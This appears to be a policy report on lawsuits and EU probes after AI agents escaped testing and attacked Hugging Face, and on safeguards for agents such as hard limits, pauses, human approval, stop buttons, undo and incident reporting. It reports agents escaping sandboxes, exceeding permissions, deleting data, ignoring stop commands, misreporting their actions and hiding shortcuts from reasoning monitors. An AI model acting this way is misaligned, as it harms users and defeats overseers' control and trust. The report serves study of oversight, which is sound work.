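On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. It did not accuse either defendant of intending the attack.

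The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It describes the risk in general terms, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a warning is more blameworthy than missing one, but either could support the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because the company had promised constant oversight.

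California alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but has publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number alone does not establish that the other incidents were comparable to that attack, but the complaint does allege several other serious ones, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held health information.

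California and OpenAI disagree about why useful details of the incidents are missing. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's claim that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

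The company also said that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could backfire as a legal defence, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it.

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The civil penalties are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Misleading statements to many consumers could add many more violations, but the court order would probably still matter more.

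The public nuisance claim may be the harder one to win. In a California case, the courts held lead paint manufacturers liable because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. California similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But lead paint remained on the walls of many homes, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended in July, so the state will need to show a continuing danger. AB 316 may not help the state much, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits an injured company better than a state suing for the public. No court had ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

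### The European Commission's planned investigations

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it has requested information and is assessing both companies' replies.

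The Commission would act under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but a fine does not compensate anyone whose systems the agents entered. It could argue that the company had failed to assess the risks of its own testing, without having to show that the company intended the attacks.

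Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers it (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. If the exemption applies, a developer could face stricter duties for a model it sells with safeguards than for a more dangerous one it tests without them.

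## What monitoring catches and what it misses

Courts and regulators usually act after a harm, but an operator can act sooner by limiting what a system can do, interrupting it while it runs, or keeping a way to undo its actions. Limits that nobody can override have the best record, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. Human supervision works poorly for fast systems. Most safeguards also cover only one system at a time, so they can miss harm spread in small amounts across many systems.

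### Limits before the system acts

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The error was a person's rather than a program's, but the orders were then subject to most of the kinds of control that an operator can place on a delegated system. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm £27.8 million, and the regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) records how each control performed.

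| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard limits on single orders, which the trader could not override | Stopped $248 billion |
| 711 warnings in one pop-up window | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it, and $196 billion went ahead |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Stopped $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once trading began | Suspended orders worth $163 billion |
| A team monitoring for disorderly trading | Raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders |

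Citigroup's alert window showed 18 warnings at a time, and the trader could dismiss the rest without scrolling down. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* criticises how easily traders could click through them. In just under 14 minutes, the trading program sold shares worth $1.4 billion. Citigroup lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares briefly fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close.

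The London desk lacked the most useful limit, a hard ceiling on the value of a whole basket, although the New York desk had used one since 2013. London's only hard ceiling on value was $2 billion per order, so a basket of 349 orders, each just under that, could have reached almost $700 billion without being blocked by it. Citigroup later added a basket ceiling of $4 billion, about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. Smaller errors could still get through, but a much lower ceiling might block ordinary business.

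American brokers have to set limits of this kind under the market-access rule, which the SEC adopted six months after the Flash Crash. Under SEC staff guidance, a broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold, and must reject single orders with an unreasonable price or size. *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (Federal Register, 2010) generally requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control".

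The rule does not guarantee that the limits work, as Knight Capital's unconnected $2 million limit showed. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists common failings. Some brokers set unreasonable thresholds or have no adequate procedure for reversing temporary increases. Others rely on several separate controls without considering them together. Citigroup made a similar mistake with a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move. It raised the trigger from 5 to 15 per cent at the start of the pandemic and did not review the change for two years.

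Limits on price and size would probably not have stopped the mutual fund's program in the Flash Crash. The fund could afford the sale, and the program split it into ordinary-looking orders. The selling was dangerous because of its total effect on a market that was running out of buyers. FINRA recommends checking the cumulative effect of the small orders that make up a large one, which comes closer to detecting this danger.

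The closest thing to a hard limit for an AI agent is a narrow permission. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition in a prompt is only "a request the agent weighs against others". The kind of permission matters as well as its size. OpenAI's Operator agent bought eggs for $31 when nobody had asked it to buy them. A $50 spending limit would have allowed the purchase, but an agent that could only report prices would have returned a list of them instead.

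Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox, an environment that isolates an agent from everything outside it, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Permissions also tend to remain after they are needed. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which access a person had granted for one purpose gradually extended to others. An expiry date would limit this but would lead to more requests for access.

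### Pausing a market

US exchanges also interrupt trading automatically. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It does so again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent it closes the market for the day. A separate system, introduced after the Flash Crash, keeps each share's price within a moving band and pauses trading in that share if the price stays at the edge of the band.

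Both systems performed poorly on 24 August 2015, when a sell-off in Asia spread to New York. By 9:35 am the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had dropped 7.8 per cent, but the index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent, so the market-wide breaker did not trip. According to an SEC research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index showed a smaller fall because it used prices from each share's home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

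The pauses for individual securities had the opposite problem. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 of them, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like shares themselves. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper. This is hard when many of the holdings have not opened for trading. But missing prices cannot fully explain the price swings, because a fund that held only Nasdaq shares, which had opened on time, also swung wildly.

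Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with the withdrawal of traders who usually stand ready to buy and sell, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. A pause gives buyers time to return but doesn't ensure that they will. According to the ICI, the fund industry's trade body, some pauses began within a minute of a security opening or reopening.

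### Whether pauses calm sellers or hurry them

A trading halt might cause the selling it is meant to prevent. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model of this by finance professor Hui Chen and three co-authors. Investors cannot trade during a halt, so they must bear the risk of any news that arrives. Some therefore sell before the halt, the price has to drop to attract buyers, and the drop brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

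Chen and his co-authors found a matching pattern in trades of the E-mini from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile as the market neared a threshold, and volatility rose faster close to the trigger. But when a market has already fallen 6 per cent, there is usually bad news, which would make prices volatile even without a threshold. China's experience is more suggestive. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker with a trigger of only 5 per cent. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

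The four US trading halts of March 2020 produced conflicting evidence on whether circuit breakers calm markets. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold, a pattern known as the magnet effect. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found the reverse, with traders holding back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest.

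Exchanges and trading firms reviewed the same halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market, because prices became steadier after reopening. But they were judging their own rules and had no comparable day without a halt. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data and thought the market would probably have coped without the halts.

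Studies of Chinese limits on individual share prices disagree too. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports that sell orders soared near the lower limit and buy orders vanished on crash days. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed as prices approached a limit, especially the lower one. Both could be right if a limit calms traders on an ordinary bad day but frightens them in a crash. The choice of trigger therefore matters a great deal, and Chen recommends setting it well outside a market's normal price swings.

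### People who approve each step

Operators of AI agents often rely on a person to approve the agent's next step before it proceeds. People who get too many of these requests stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's engineers call "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure does not prove that users are careless.

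In an Anthropic test reported by the software blog Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The share that people blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's performance did not decline.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default in its own product, and testers may be less careful in a test than with their own files, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The classifier still misses some dangerous commands. If a company's agents attempt 100 a month, it would miss about 11 at the measured rate.

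The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. People seem to read plans but approve individual commands without reading them closely, so an operator could reserve staff review for plans and the few commands that are hard to reverse. Plan review alone would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent improvised it after hitting a login problem.

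Supervising a machine that usually works also dulls people's attention, as in the Uber crash. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months before his death. During 37 minutes of automated driving on his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite seven visual warnings and six audible ones.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, a person who steps in when an AI system fails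 may do worse than someone who never used one.

### Stopping an agent in time

Wang and colleagues found that in 60 of their 695 incidents, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent was leading the task in 54 of these, including the PocketOS incident. The table compares the nine-second PocketOS deletion with how long people took to respond in other cases.

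| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| PocketOS's agent deletes the database | 9 seconds |
| Staff in Chicago halt futures trading after a market-wide breaker trips in March 2020 | About 1 minute |
| Citigroup's trader notices that something is wrong | About 10 minutes |
| Citigroup's trader cancels the orders | About 14 minutes |
| Citigroup's monitoring team emails colleagues about the orders | About 34 minutes |

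A person who is waiting for a known signal can press a button in well under a second. The times in the table are longer because people usually have to notice a problem, work out its cause and find the right control. Even the Chicago staff, who were already on a conference call with the stock exchanges before each halt, took about a minute to act.

Even a quick command to stop may not work. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent begin deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

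In the email case, the control that worked was outside the conversation with the agent. Wang and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly and argue that users need an option between full delegation and switching the agent off. For example, an operator could provide a button that cuts off an agent's access to email but lets it finish other work. A better button would make little difference when a deletion takes nine seconds, so the operator would have to block or delay the command.

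### Undoing the damage

Railway now has a 48-hour grace period for deletions. An agent can still give the command, but people then have two days to discover the mistake, which is far more realistic than expecting them to react in nine seconds. Keeping the data longer takes some storage, and the policy would need an exception for data that the law requires a company to erase promptly.

Wang and colleagues stress that an operator has to plan in advance how to reverse an agent's actions, because a harmful action may destroy whatever is needed to undo it. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place,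 and a backup of the user's own files would not have helped.

Logs can show what happened and whether it is still happening, but they cannot reverse it. A log of commands is more reliable than an agent's own account, as the false "confession" about rollback at Replit showed. Some developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes as it works. Penalising shortcuts in that reasoning can make them less visible without stopping them, as Google found in October 2026.

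### Tracing an agent to its owner

A third party who receives a flood of messages has no access to the sender's logs, and the company that hosts the model cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. The marker strings of Chocron and colleagues link the agent's outside activity to the host's logs. For example, if a customer complains about the subscription shop's agent, an authorised investigator can send the agent an invented reference number and note the time. The host then has only a few minutes of logs to search. It can warn the shop or suspend the agent without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

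In tests with ordinary operators who were not trying to hide, the host recovered every such string that reached the model. The main difficulty was getting the string to the model, because an agent may summarise a web page before passing it on. Visible text survived better than hidden page data. Where wording is likely to change, as in a phone call, an investigator can use a combination of topics and styles instead. With five such features, the method identified 96.4 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked ones.

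With an error rate of 1.5 per cent, 10,000 unrelated conversations in the same few minutes would produce 150 false matches, so someone must check the resulting list of suspects. The method also works only if the host keeps logs and agrees to search them. It cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own machines, and when it does find an account, that may not be enough to identify the person behind it.

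### Duties to report

Two recent laws require some developers to report incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

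The law's definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by the theft or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the catastrophic risk. The PocketOS deletion would not count. Lawyers could argue either way about the attack on Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt but agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions during a test of hacking ability.

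The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must also report them, normally within 15 days. The Act's definition of a serious incident is wider than that in California's law and includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But neither law would require a small software company to report that its coding agent had erased a customer's data.

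The questions on the form also limit how useful reports are. Wang and colleagues found that the two main public databases do not record how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. With those details, investigators could compare safeguards as well as count failures.

### Harm that no single monitor can find

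All of these measures start from one system, one account or one incident. Suppose 30 companies each use a retention agent limited to one message per customer per week. Someone who subscribes to all 30 services could get 30 messages a week, and every company's log would show that its agent had obeyed the limit. An email provider could detect the problem by counting messages per recipient instead of per sender.

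Detecting the harms from feeds and prices also requires measurements across a whole population. A feed may change each reader's attitudes too little for anyone to notice. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 standard deviations. If researchers compare two groups of 100 people, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.14, which would hide the effect. With 10,000 people in each group, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.014, which is small enough for the effect to be detected.

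A platform would have to vary the ranking by region to also capture changes in what politicians and publishers post. The number of regions then matters more than the number of users, because people in one region share the same local news and politics. The result could still be uncertain with twenty regions of a million users each.

A competition authority could monitor a market for increases in margins that begin when competing sellers adopt pricing software. German petrol stations must report every price change to the country's competition authority, and this record made the research by Assad and colleagues possible. Few other industries keep such a record. An authority could use an unexplained rise in margins to decide which sellers' software to test together, though the rise would not prove that the programs had learned to avoid competing.

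Financial regulators have gone furthest in this direction. After the Flash Crash, the SEC required exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a combined record of orders in US shares and options, including orders that never lead to a trade. It does not cover futures, so it would still not include the E-mini sales that began the crash or the false orders Sarao placed that day.
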